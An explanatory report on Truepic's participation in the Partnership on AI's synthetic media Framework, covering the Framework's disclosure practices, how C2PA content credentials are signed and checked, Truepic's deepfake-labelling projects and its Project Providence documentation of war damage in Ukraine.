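# Truepic and the Partnership on AI's Synthetic Media Framework

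## The February 2023 framework and the kinds of disclosure it asks for

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit that brings together companies, civil society groups, media organisations and academics to write guidance on AI. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, named DeepMind, Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft as its founders. According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws require as many board directors from nonprofits as from companies. On 27 February 2023, PAI published "Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media: A Framework for Collective Action" (the Framework), which gives voluntary recommendations for those who build, make or distribute AI-generated images, sound and video.

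Truepic is a US company that attaches signed records of origin to photographs, videos and AI-generated files. It joined the Framework in September 2023 and later contributed a case study on photographs of war damage in Ukraine.

Claire Leibowicz, PAI's head of AI and media integrity, recalled in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that PAI's work on synthetic media dates to 2019, well before ChatGPT. By early 2023, AI-generated art and music had reached a mass public. PAI launched the framework because industry experts believed synthetic media created new opportunities for creativity and, if unchecked, for misinformation and manipulation, according to PAI's launch announcement, *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*. PAI also wanted common norms so that companies would not compete by dropping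 safeguards.

Drafting ran from January 2022 to January 2023. More than 50 organisations took part, including startups, social media platforms, newsrooms, human rights groups and universities, and PAI counts over a hundred individual contributors. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks. According to the FAQ on the Framework's website, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, PAI kept the final say over the wording and deliberately limited policymakers' role.

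Ten organisations, which PAI calls launch partners, joined at the launch. They were the software company Adobe, the public broadcasters BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights organisation WITNESS, and three startups that sell synthetic media tools. Of the startups, Synthesia and D-ID make AI video and Respeecher clones voices.

### What counts as synthetic media

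Partnership on AI's seven-page *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) defines synthetic media as visual, auditory or multimodal content "generated or modified (commonly via artificial intelligence)". The word "commonly" means that AI is not required, so a face swap made by hand in a photo editor would count. PAI adds that such media is often realistic enough to fool an average person and may simulate objects, people or events.

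PAI wrote the Framework for audiovisual media and says only that it may be useful for text. The Framework focuses on highly realistic material, but PAI acknowledges that what seems realistic depends on the audience, and that a crude fake can still do harm in cases such as intimate image abuse.

PAI does not treat synthetic media as harmful in itself, and names entertainment, art, satire, education and research as possible responsible uses. It also lists six techniques that people can use responsibly or harmfully, such as showing a real person saying something they never said, or deleting an object from an authentic picture. An appendix lists 14 harms that people can cause with synthetic media, from fraud and blackmail to election manipulation. The list does not include the harm a politician does by dismissing a genuine video as a deepfake.

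### Twenty practices and two kinds of disclosure

The Framework has 20 numbered practices. The first three apply to everyone and cover cooperation, research and reasonable steps against harmful uses. Practices 4 to 9 are for builders, anyone who supplies the tools, from open-source developers to app stores. Practices 10 and 11 are for creators, including hobbyists. The remaining nine are for distributors and publishers, which PAI divides into "active" channels, such as news organisations that mostly publish their own material, and "passive" ones, such as platforms that mostly host other people's. One organisation can belong to several groups.

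Consent, transparency and disclosure recur throughout the framework. It asks creators to explain how they obtained consent from the people they depict (practice 10), and news organisations to make sure that consent covers distribution as well as creation (practice 17). Transparency mostly means publishing a policy and being open about what a tool can do. Disclosure means telling people, or signalling to their software, that a piece of media is synthetic, and it takes up more of the text than any other topic.

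Direct disclosure is information that a viewer or listener can perceive, such as a line reading "AI-generated" under a video. Indirect disclosure is embedded in the file for software to read, for example as signed metadata recording that an image came from a particular generator. The two often work together, as when a platform's software reads the metadata on upload and then shows a label. Watermarks can be direct, like a logo in the corner of a picture, or indirect, like Google's SynthID, a pattern in the pixels that only a detector can find. PAI drew this distinction clearly only in a later document, *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods*.

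Under Practice 5, builders should take steps to give creators and distributors a means of direct or indirect disclosure, depending on the use. For example, a company that sells a video generator could offer a visible label, write metadata into every export, or do both.

Practice 6 asks builders to make "best efforts" to put indirect disclosure into their code, datasets, models and software, so that the signal does not depend on a user remembering to add it. PAI says good disclosure should reduce speculation about the content, resist tampering and forgery, be accurate, and convey any uncertainty without feeding more speculation. In a note, PAI acknowledges that durable disclosure is still an open research problem.

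In Practice 8, Partnership on AI (PAI) asks builders to research, develop and deploy watermarks or cryptographically bound provenance (a record of where a file came from and how it changed). These should last, be discoverable, protect privacy and be available as open source. Builders should also make manipulation as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism". These two goals conflict because customers want pictures without telltale flaws, and PAI gives no rule for how much realism a builder should give up. Openness also carries a risk, since PAI notes in the glossary that detectors open to everyone are easier for adversaries to exploit.

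Under practice 11, creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially when knowing about them would change how an audience understands the content, and should use the tools that builders provide. By this test, disclosure matters for an invented speech by a candidate but hardly at all for a retouched sky in a holiday video.

Under practice 12, distributors disclose other people's synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it. PAI sets no threshold for confidence, so a platform with a poor detector and one with a good detector can both follow the practice while labelling very different shares of what they host.

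Practice 16 is the only one of the twenty practices that recommends attaching provenance to real recordings. It says that active channels, such as news organisations, should "work towards" provenance infrastructure for "both non-synthetic and synthetic media", with due respect for privacy. "Work towards" is weak wording, and the practice does not address camera makers, phone makers or social platforms. Because the framework is about synthetic media, it is not surprising that it has only one sentence on proving that real photographs are real.

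### How C2PA signing and checking work

In practices 5, 11 and 12, PAI gives C2PA as an example of indirect disclosure, and in practice 16 as a way to build provenance infrastructure. C2PA is both the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity and the open technical standard it publishes. According to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. Two of the framework's ten launch partners, and Truepic, had therefore helped to found the coalition before PAI recommended its standard. OpenAI was on the coalition's steering committee by the time the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts published *Content Credentials* (2025), and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined the committee.

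The standard defines a signed record called Content Credentials, which some cameras support.

1. The camera puts the file's bytes through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the permitted functions, gives a number of 256 bits. The calculation skips the stretch of the file that holds the record, because a record cannot contain a hash of itself.
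2. The camera writes a set of statements, or "assertions", about the picture: which camera took it, perhaps when and where, and what happened to it ("created", for example). For an AI-generated image, a field identifies the source as an AI system. The hash from step 1 is an assertion too. As C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper, every record must contain that hash and a statement of actions.
3. The camera lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a structure called the claim. It then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that belongs to the signer.
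4. The signature travels with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to that signer. Web browsers rely on the same type of certificate to recognise a bank's website.
5. The viewer's software uses the public key to check the signature. It checks whether the certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list, and it looks for any sign that the issuer has revoked it. Then it recalculates the hashes of the assertions and of the picture, and compares them with the signed ones.

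Under C2PA's technical specification, a record is "valid" if it is intact and carries a working signature, and "trusted" if the software also has reason to accept the signer's certificate. The distinction matters because anyone can make their own certificate and sign with it.

A toy example shows why changing one pixel is enough to break the match. Suppose a picture has four grey pixels with brightness values 200, 120, 60 and 15, and a toy hash multiplies each value by its position, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. The sum is 200 + 240 + 180 + 60 = 680, so the camera signs the number 80. Now someone lightens the third pixel from 60 to 61, a change too small to see. The sum becomes 683, so the viewer's software computes 83, finds 80 in the signed record and reports a mismatch. The forger could write 83 into the record, but then the assertion would no longer match the signed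 claim, and a new signature from the same signer requires the private key.

A forger can defeat the toy hash by also darkening the first pixel by 3, which returns the total to 680 and hides the change. SHA-256 is meant to prevent this. It has 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs, roughly 10<sup>77</sup>, and in its plain-language explainer C2PA calls a false match, accidental or deliberate, practically impossible.

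The same sensitivity causes problems with legitimate changes. When a social media platform shrinks a photograph, it alters the file's bytes, and the match fails just as it would for a forgery. C2PA has two remedies. Editing software that supports the standard can sign a new record that contains the old one. If a file has lost its record, an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image can let software find a copy of the record stored online. C2PA calls this second remedy durable Content Credentials, and it is the part of the standard closest to what practice 8 recommends.

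A valid signature from a trusted signer establishes who signed the file and that nobody has altered the signed content since. The signer is the certificate holder, typically the party behind a device or piece of software, and the core standard does not cover the photographer's identity. The specification also separates assertions the signer made from ones the software only gathered, so the signer does not vouch for everything in the record.

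The signature does not prove that the scene is real. A camera will sign photographs of staged and real explosions alike, and both will pass every check. C2PA states that provenance alone cannot show whether content is accurate, and the NSA and its partners agree. They also warn against distrusting a file because it has no credentials, since people leave them out for privacy or because their equipment cannot produce them.

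### What supporters owe

An organisation that formally joins the Framework, called a supporter, must take part in PAI's community of practice, where supporters compare experience with the recommendations, and contribute one case example or analysis a year. For 2023, the FAQ added attendance at one or two meetings. PAI states that it "will not be auditing or certifying organizations", and the text contains no penalty for a supporter that ignores a practice.

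Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies deepfakes, welcomed the attempt to start a conversation but told MIT Technology Review that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work". OpenAI can limit its own image generator, but Stability AI, the startup behind the open-source image model Stable Diffusion, had not joined, and its users could still make deepfakes. Farid wanted compulsory watermarks on all AI-generated content, and he wanted cloud providers and app stores to ban services that let people make sexual deepfakes. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, which all belonged to PAI, run such businesses.

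PAI describes the Framework as guidance that should change over time, and the FAQ compares it to "a constitution, not a set of laws". PAI planned to review it every year and let its steering committee call for a review at any time. It presented the Framework as a complement to regulation such as the EU's AI Act, and Leibowicz has likewise said that it does not replace regulation.

This is a fair description of the document, but it does not answer Farid's objection, because a company can ignore an up-to-date recommendation as easily as an old one. The revisions have also been slight. A page of PAI's website that lists the November 2024 case studies gives the twenty practices almost word for word as they were at the launch. PAI has put its later thinking into separate publications, such as the glossary and *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025).

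The duty to report has produced more. The same page lists one case from each of 18 supporters, rather than one a year from each. Outsiders can hold a company to what it says in its case, though each organisation writes its own account.

The standard that PAI recommends has stricter arrangements than the Framework. C2PA now runs a conformance programme in which makers of cameras and software sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that their products write or read Content Credentials correctly. However, the programme tests products, and PAI lets each supporter of the Framework decide whether to use Content Credentials or any other form of disclosure.

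## Truepic joins in September 2023 and what it brought

Truepic (2023) announced on 26 September that it had joined the framework, seven months after the ten launch partners. Three much larger companies had joined in the meantime. Meta and Microsoft became supporters on 14 June 2023, as Axios reported in *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"*, and Google followed on 14 July, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*.

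Truepic was the only company among the five organisations that joined the framework in September 2023. The other four were Code for Africa, a network for data journalism and civic technology; Meedan, a nonprofit that makes fact-checking software; Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse; and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Partnership on AI's *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework* lists 18 supporters in total. Claire Leibowicz of PAI presented the five newcomers as a source of civil society, academic and startup views on disclosure.

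Truepic's *2023 in review* gives 26 September as the date the company joined, but its entry for the Framework's launch on 27 February also calls Truepic "a proud partner of PAI's Framework", which could make readers think it joined earlier.

### The stated reasons and the commercial interest

Jeff McGregor, Truepic's chief executive, called joining "a natural progression" of the company's work on authenticity and disclosure. He said Truepic had long believed that secure provenance was the best way to make the internet more transparent. Leibowicz said AI-generated media had become so easy to make and share that companies urgently needed to adopt transparency practices, and she welcomed Truepic for its technology for disclosing how content was created and edited. Truepic announced no new policy or product changes in the same release, and promised to "continue" the kind of project it was already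 doing.

This is unsurprising, because the Framework recommended C2PA, a standard that Truepic had helped found and had already built a product on. McGregor described the product to Hendrix (2023) in April 2023, in *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*. Customers get software that signs each photo or video, backed by a certificate authority that Truepic runs, so they don't have to build any of it themselves. McGregor put the price at "fractions and fractions of a penny per certificate". That price is profitable only at enormous volume, and he said that Truepic wanted all content generated on the internet to be signed.

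The Framework was also useful to Truepic in Washington. Two months after the company joined, Mounir Ibrahim, then its executive vice president, submitted a statement to a Senate forum. In the statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ibrahim, 2023), he wrote that "other experts in the field" considered Content Credentials necessary for AI-generated output, and cited the Framework as evidence. He did not mention in that passage that Truepic supported the Framework. He also called C2PA "a leading disclosure mechanism" in the Framework, which is a generous reading, since the Framework offers C2PA as an example and also accepts watermarks.

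Truepic stood to gain from a legal duty to label. That makes it a poor fit for the explanation Axios suggested when Meta and Microsoft joined, that technology companies usually write best practices together to head off formal regulation. McGregor told Hendrix that some companies would probably need "legislative pressure" before they displayed Content Credentials, and he complained that slow platforms were blocking creators who wanted to be transparent. Even without a labeling law, the Framework put Truepic in regular contact with TikTok, Meta and Google, whose platforms had to display Content Credentials for its product to be of much use.

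There is also a good case for the more charitable reading. Truepic had worked on authenticating photographs since the mid-2010s, years before C2PA existed, and by September 2023 it had signed synthetic media in two public projects. Few supporters had firsthand experience of what goes wrong in signing a file and showing the record to a viewer. The C2PA standard is also open, so recommending it does not lock anyone into buying from Truepic. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, started its scheme for certifying news publishers with Truepic as certificate authority and later added a competitor, GlobalSign.

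Both readings are probably right. Truepic's experience makes its reports on signing useful, but its endorsement is weak evidence that signing is the best form of disclosure, because the company had built its business on signing before the Framework was written.

### What Truepic did for the makers of synthetic media

The Framework has no separate group for a company that sells disclosure tools to builders, creators and publishers. The builder group comes closest, but Truepic did not generate the media in any of the projects below.

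| Project | Who made the media | What Truepic supplied | Closest practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mirror of Reflection" video, April 2023 | Revel.ai, as builder and creator | Signing tools and a display for the record | 5 and 11 |
| Political deepfakes for an MIT study, 2023 | The researchers, as creators | Signing, display software and funding | 11 |
| Hugging Face tool, October 2023 | Users of open-source models, as creators | A free space for signing their output | 5 and 8 |
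| ChatGPT images, 2024 | OpenAI as builder, its users as creators | The certificates behind the signatures | 5 and 6 |
| BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada trial, 2024 | The broadcasters, as publishers | Certificates | 16 |

Practice 8, on developing and deploying watermarks or cryptographic provenance, is the one Truepic most clearly carries out itself. It does so only partially, because PAI wants the technology to be available as open source, while Truepic's signing service is a commercial product built on an open standard.

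On 4 April 2023, Truepic, the Amsterdam studio Revel.ai and the author Nina Schick released what Truepic called the first digitally transparent deepfake (*First Digitally Transparent "Deepfake" Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet*, 2023). According to Truepic's *What happens if real is actually fake?*, the team filmed Schick from many angles, and Revel.ai trained a model of her on the footage. Revel.ai then generated the video, and Truepic's tools signed the file. Viewers who hover over an icon in the corner see a panel stating that the video contains AI-generated content, that Revel.ai made it, and when. If anyone alters the file, the icon disappears.

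The video therefore had both kinds of disclosure, a signed record for software and a panel for people. But the panel needed a video player that could read the record, and McGregor acknowledged to Hendrix that neither YouTube nor the independent players had adopted the standard. Truepic worked around this with an embed code that included a compatible player. If someone had uploaded a plain copy to YouTube that month, viewers would have seen a convincing fake with no icon.

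Schick had given her permission, as Axios reported in *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself* (2023). Her consent was easy to obtain because she was a partner in the project, and SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*, an undated biography on the website of the American actors' union, lists Truepic among the companies she advises. The panel that McGregor described does not mention her permission, so a viewer would have had to learn of it from the publicity. The "consenting creators" in Truepic's release are creators who choose to attach a record, not people who consent to being depicted.

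The MIT study *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. It ran five preregistered experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, using mostly speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. For the later experiments, the researchers made 32 new deepfakes, 16 with a voice actor and 16 with cloned voices. Participants recognised 83% of the voice-actor deepfakes and 72% of the cloned-voice deepfakes as fabricated.

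These were convincing fakes of a sitting president and his predecessor, and the researchers worried that copies would circulate without their context. In the later experiments, participants also didn't learn which speeches were fake until the end. The team therefore put signed versions on a public website, which it used to debrief participants and which anyone who found a copy elsewhere could consult. Truepic's *Enabling ethical AI research through provenance disclosure* reports over 30 signed videos and shows a sample record, dated 15 May 2023, that names MIT Media Lab as the maker. According to Truepic's newsletter *AI continues to challenge sensory reality online*, no earlier deepfake study had debriefed its participants with C2PA.

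This is a sensible use of signing, and it is close to what creators should do under practice 11. It doesn't show that signing protects viewers, because participants saw the records only after answering and the experiments did not test the effect of a label. Someone who sees an unsigned copy on social media would also have to know that the website exists. Groh and colleagues disclose that Truepic paid to recruit participants and supported the signing. The main finding, that people judge video more accurately than transcripts, does not obviously favor Truepic's product.

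Within a month of joining, Truepic announced two further projects. On 5 October 2023 it opened a free space on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where people could attach Content Credentials to images from open-source generators. The space included an experiment that combined C2PA with a watermark from the company Steg.ai. This partly answered Hany Farid's complaint that the Framework could not reach users of open models. Users willing to disclose that their images were AI-generated now had a way to do so, but someone making a deepfake to deceive has no reason to use it. On 24 October Truepic and Qualcomm announced a phone chip that can sign both camera pictures and AI-generated ones inside a protected area of the processor. Building the signing into the hardware comes closer to what practice 6 recommends, though phone makers and app developers still have to switch it on.

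Truepic's arrangement with the widest reach came in 2024, when OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model. On 19 November, Ibrahim (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, told a Senate subcommittee that Truepic provided "the Certificate Authority that backs the C2PA signature" on them. OpenAI generates the image and writes the record. Truepic's certificate certifies that the signing key belongs to OpenAI, which lets other companies' software trust the record. Platforms such as LinkedIn, Instagram and Facebook can then recognise it and alert users that AI made the picture.

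At least three of the ten launch partners have used Truepic's certificates, including the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the IPTC trial. This supports both explanations for why Truepic joined, because these organisations found its expertise worth using and were also its customers.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses Truepic in late 2026. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had passed C2PA's conformance programme but did not mention Truepic. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, conforming products must use a certificate that leads back to an authority on C2PA's own list, but that rule does not identify OpenAI's supplier. In its current help pages, OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT images still carry Content Credentials but does not name the authority. A certificate names its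 issuer, so inspecting the record in a new ChatGPT image would show whether OpenAI still uses Truepic.

Signing is now a smaller part of OpenAI's disclosure work. Its images carry a SynthID watermark as well as the signed record, because a screenshot or file conversion can remove the record. Its audio has only the watermark. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora, whose output also carried Content Credentials.

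In 2023 Ibrahim warned the Senate against relying on watermarks that only one company can read. He argued that if the company keeps the decoder secret, other platforms cannot detect the mark, and if it publishes the decoder, forgers can learn to add or remove it. OpenAI addresses this with a public checking service that lets people test a file without giving them the decoder. This partly solves the problem, but the service looks only for signals associated with OpenAI's tools.

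### Consent, harmful uses and published policies

All of this work concerns disclosure, which is only part of what the Framework covers. In June 2023 PAI's spokesperson, Aimee Bataclan, told Axios that its recommendations "go beyond disclosure" to informed consent, responsible and harmful uses, and broader transparency. She was distinguishing the Framework from the Content Authenticity Initiative, Adobe's project to promote provenance records, but the same distinction applies to Truepic's services.

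An app that turns photographs of classmates into sexual images could sign every picture with an accurate record showing that it was AI-generated, which app made it, and when. The signature would be valid but would not help the victim, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real. A label can do more against a fake recording of a school principal making racist remarks, where the damage comes from people believing it. Even then, it helps only if the forger used a tool that signs its output and left the record in place.

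Truepic's executives know about the first kind of harm. McGregor raised non-consensual deepfake pornography with Hendrix, and Ibrahim told the Senate subcommittee in 2024 about a study in ten countries in which 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims. But the remedy Ibrahim recommended was provenance, which deals with deception far better than with abuse.

The Framework also asks companies to publish policies on how people may use their technology. Truepic's writing about choice mostly concerns the person who makes the file. Ibrahim told the Senate in 2023 that phones should not sign real photographs by default, and that creators should decide whether to turn signing on and what information to include. This protects the photographer's privacy but does not address what the people in the picture agreed to.

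Truepic does not say what consent a customer must obtain, or name any use for which it would refuse a certificate, in its announcement that it had joined, its accounts of the Revel.ai and MIT projects, or Ibrahim's two Senate statements. Its customer terms may do so. Such a rule would have some force, because a certificate authority can reject an applicant or revoke a certificate. But the app in the example could then look for a less demanding authority or stop labelling its pictures.

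## The November 2024 case study on photographs of war damage in Ukraine

Truepic's case study for PAI is about Project Providence, a system that Truepic and Microsoft built for photographing war damage in Ukraine. PAI published the case study on 19 November 2024, in the second round of its case-study programme.

The first round of case studies came out in March 2024, a year after the Framework. Its ten cases covered transparency, consent, and responsible and harmful uses, and contributors included the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*.

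For the second round, Partnership on AI (2024) released five cases on direct disclosure, such as visible labels. Meta explained how it had changed its labels in response to users, and Microsoft described the context LinkedIn gives about media. Thorn and two Stanford researchers wrote separately about AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Leibowicz told the Content Authenticity Initiative that synthetic media policy had neglected direct disclosure. She said that even with perfect technical signals, someone would still have to convey them to people, and many formal policies did not make clear how.

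### The questions PAI asked

PAI gave contributors a template of questions, which *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reproduces beside the answers Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt gave for Stanford. The first questions cover the organisation's own practice: how it recommends labelling media, whether it shares PAI's view of what labels are for, and what criteria should decide which content gets one.

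Contributors then give a real example of content that should have carried a label, or that did carry one although it was hard to judge whether it needed it. They explain how people identified the content and what harm it could have done to the organisation's reputation, to society or to anyone else. PAI also asks what effect the label or its absence had, and whether the label reduced the harm. It suggests finding out through methods such as studying users or following press coverage.

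The question about effects is the most useful one for an outsider, because a company can describe its labels at length without knowing whether they work. In answer, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt wrote that labels do not prevent the harm of AI-generated abuse images but may help the police decide which images to investigate first. That point also applies to Ukraine, where Truepic had investigators in mind as well as the public.

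In other respects the template suits Truepic's subject badly. Its questions are about when to disclose synthetic media, and a photograph of a bombed church is not synthetic. According to Partnership on AI's short summary of the case, *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*, Truepic argued that real content needs authentication and disclosure too. PAI also credits Project Providence with documenting over 500 attacks and using its disclosures "to support prosecutors in accountability cases". This could mean that prosecutors have used the photographs, or only that the project set out to help them.

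### Project Providence

Truepic and Microsoft announced the project described in the case study on 27 March 2023, a month after PAI launched the Framework and six months before Truepic became a supporter.

Truepic supplied camera software that other developers can build into their apps (Truepic, 2023), and Microsoft supplied its Azure cloud platform. A group of documenters associated with Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a Ukrainian NGO, photographed damage to cultural heritage and national infrastructure in Kharkiv, Chernihiv, Mykolaiv, Sumy, and Kyiv and its suburbs. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded the work through ENGAGE, the international nonprofit Pact's programme for civil society groups.

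The partners wanted the photographs for accountability, advocacy and reconstruction. Serhii Mytkalyk, who chairs the NGO's board, said that transparent and authentic records would be critical for pursuing reparations and restoring what the war had destroyed.

The NGO had been collecting pictures of damage since the first days of the invasion. Interfax-Ukraine's *Digital tool Map of Destruction publishes data on 1,500 objects* (2022) reported that by June 2022 the NGO's online map held data on 1,500 damaged or destroyed objects, including houses, schools and churches. Analysts found published photographs and entered each object's address, coordinates and links to press coverage by hand. Anyone who doubted a picture on the map had to trust the analysts and whoever had published it first. With Providence, the documenters took their own photographs, and the software recorded the time and place.

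### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a documenter uses an app containing Truepic's camera software to photograph a church in Chernihiv two days after a shell tore open its roof. According to PetaPixel's *Truepic and Microsoft are Piloting a New Cloud-Based Photo Authentication Platform* (2023), the software combines the date, time, location and pixels in a cryptographic signature. Truepic specified in a later post that the software attaches the Content Credentials at the moment of capture. This leaves no time for anyone to edit the picture before the app signs it.

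The file then goes to Azure, which stores the image and maintains its record of origin. This matters because details such as attribution and captions often disappear when people share a picture, as Ho points out in the Microsoft article *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*. People who later open the church photograph through the platform can see its time, date, location and source. The record follows the C2PA standard, so other websites that support the standard can display it too.

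The signed record is indirect disclosure, and it becomes direct disclosure when software displays its details. Microsoft has since built a public verification page and a browser extension to show these details, but viewers have to be curious enough to use them.

A prosecutor would also need to know more than the details on the screen show. They give the time of the photograph, which in this example is two days after the shell landed, but not who fired it. An earlier signed photograph would help date the strike. If one taken on Monday showed the roof intact and another taken on Thursday showed the hole, the shell must have hit between the two. But documenters can rarely know in advance which church to photograph.

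### An answer to the liar's dividend

Truepic presented Providence as a defence against the liar's dividend, the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing real evidence as fake because people know convincing fakes exist. Faked pictures of the war were circulating when the project began, and Ho reports that people could not be sure which photographs were real. McGregor said the project would help prevent anyone from undermining the documenters' work by calling it false, manipulated or a deepfake "at any time moving forward".

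A valid signature is good evidence that nobody made the church photograph with an image generator or altered it afterwards. But someone who wants to deny the attack can still say that the damage is old, that Ukrainian fire caused it, or that the photographer staged the scene.

On 15 June 2026, a Russian drone hit the roof of the cathedral at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a famous monastery, and the building burned. According to the Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026), Russian propaganda channels shared two pictures of photographers supposedly setting up their equipment outside before the strike, to suggest that Ukraine had staged it. A third picture, of flames rising between the domes, spread alongside authentic photographs of the fire. All three appeared to carry a SynthID watermark, a sign that AI may have been used to generate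 or edit them. A Ukrainian church spokesman was the first to post the picture of the flames publicly, and could not remember who had sent it to him. Meta later put "false information" labels on genuine photographs of the fire as well, then removed the labels and blamed a technical error.

A signed photograph from that night would have given newsrooms a picture with a known time, place and source, and a good reason not to use the one from the spokesman. It would have done much less to rebut the claim that the fire was staged, since photographers waiting for a staged fire could also have signed their pictures. It would have prevented Meta's mistake only if Meta's software had checked for a signature before applying the label.

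Signing some photographs may also make people doubt unsigned ones. Andrew Jenks, who directs media provenance at Microsoft and chairs C2PA, told Ho that as provenance information gets easier to find, people may become more sceptical of material that lacks it. In Ukraine, that scepticism would affect most of the existing evidence, including the photographs the NGO had gathered from other people for its map.

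### Whether prosecutors used the photographs

Truepic and its partners clearly built the system and put it to use. Truepic reported at the end of 2023 that documenters had recorded thousands of images with it. There is much less evidence that the photographs achieved what the partners wanted, and PAI's summary does not name a prosecutor, court or case.

*The struggle to preserve the historical memory of Ukraine*, the NGO Anti-Corruption Headquarters' own account from 2024, does not name one either. The NGO used the Truepic app in a study of damaged heritage sites and ranked Ukraine's regions by their losses, with Kharkiv first at 279 sites. The ranking's numbers came from regional governments, not from the photographs, and three regions refused to supply any, citing national security. In Luhansk, all 34 damaged sites were in occupied territory or the combat zone, where a camera app is of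 little use because documenters can't get there.

The NGO says it can use the data as evidence because the app stores metadata, and it hopes that records of the damage will be used in international courts. Both statements describe possible uses of the photographs, but when PAI published the case, Ibrahim said that it showed the technology's "real-world impact", including greater accountability.

Ukrainian prosecutors publish figures on damaged heritage that are much larger than Providence's total, but the two counts measure different things. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has damaged or destroyed nearly 2,000 Ukrainian cultural heritage sites* (2026) reported the prosecutors' figures in June, and ArmyInform's *Almost 2,000 Ukrainian Cultural Heritage Sites Damaged or Destroyed by Russia’s Actions* reported them in August.

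| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Providence | Attacks documented | Over 500 | By November 2024 |
| Ukraine's culture ministry | Heritage sites damaged or destroyed | 1,073 | May 2024 |
| UNESCO | Cultural sites with confirmed damage | 536 | June 2026 |
| Ukrainian prosecutors | Heritage sites damaged or destroyed | 1,990 | August 2026 |

Providence did not necessarily cover a quarter of the damaged sites, because one attack can damage several buildings, several attacks can hit the same one, and the documenters also photographed infrastructure. UNESCO's count is lower than the prosecutors' partly because UNESCO checks damage against satellite images and site inspections, and partly because it defines cultural property more narrowly. Signed photographs might help UNESCO confirm more sites, but they would not change its definition.

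By June 2026, prosecutors had opened more than 240 criminal cases over crimes against cultural heritage and named 15 suspects. The August report gives a lower number, 11 members of Russia's armed forces whom the authorities had notified of suspicion over the destruction of cultural property. The June total may also include civilians, such as people suspected of removing artefacts from occupied territory, but neither outlet explains the difference or mentions Providence. Investigators also have other evidence, such as the missile fragments they recovered at a Kyiv film studio in June 2026, so the existence of these cases does not show that Truepic's photographs contributed to them.

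Ukrainian courts have considered similar photographs from another app. eyeWitness to Atrocities, a nonprofit founded by the International Bar Association, makes a camera app that computes a hash of each file at capture and compares it with a new hash on upload. The nonprofit also keeps a log of everyone who opens the file. By May 2025, people in Ukraine had submitted more than 55,000 photos, videos and audio recordings, and parties had used footage from the app in four court cases, according to the International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness*. Three were compensation claims for damaged property in Kharkiv. The fourth was a tax dispute involving a company whose bombed office had contained its financial records.

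None of the four was a war crimes trial, and the association does not report whether the other side challenged the footage or how much weight the judges gave it. Even so, the cases suggest that Providence's photographs could be most useful in compensation claims. The owner has to prove that a building was damaged, which is close to what a photograph shows, whereas a war crimes prosecutor also has to prove who was responsible. Mytkalyk's hope for reparations therefore looks more realistic than PAI's reference to prosecutors.

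Lawyers were still learning how to question this type of evidence after PAI published the case. Starling Lab's *Training British Barristers in Interrogating Authenticated Digital Evidence* (2025) describes a July 2025 mock hearing where British barristers practised cross-examining an expert witness in a fictional scenario that included C2PA metadata.

The project's clearest result so far is Content Integrity, a set of tools that Microsoft offered to political campaigns, election organisations and journalists in 2024. Ho writes that the prototype in Ukraine led to it. Truepic's camera software became part of the tools, and Truepic called that work a natural extension of Providence. This shows that Microsoft thought the technology worth developing, but it doesn't show whether the technology had convinced a sceptical viewer or a judge.

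The photographs may have to be kept for a long time before anyone needs them in court. Ukraine's prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, said in June 2026 that crimes against cultural heritage have no statute of limitations. USAID, which paid for the programme behind the documenters' work, has since closed. Hyperallergic's *Trump's Funding Freeze Leaves Ukrainian Cultural Heritage in Limbo* reported that an earlier freeze on US federal funding left another Ukrainian project, which digitises museum collections, with an uncertain future. These funding losses don't show what happened to Providence, but they are a reason to keep copies in more than one place. A C2PA record can be embedded in the image file, so an archive with the complete file could still check it without Microsoft's storage.

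## Labelling real media as well as synthetic media, and how well signed photographs hold up

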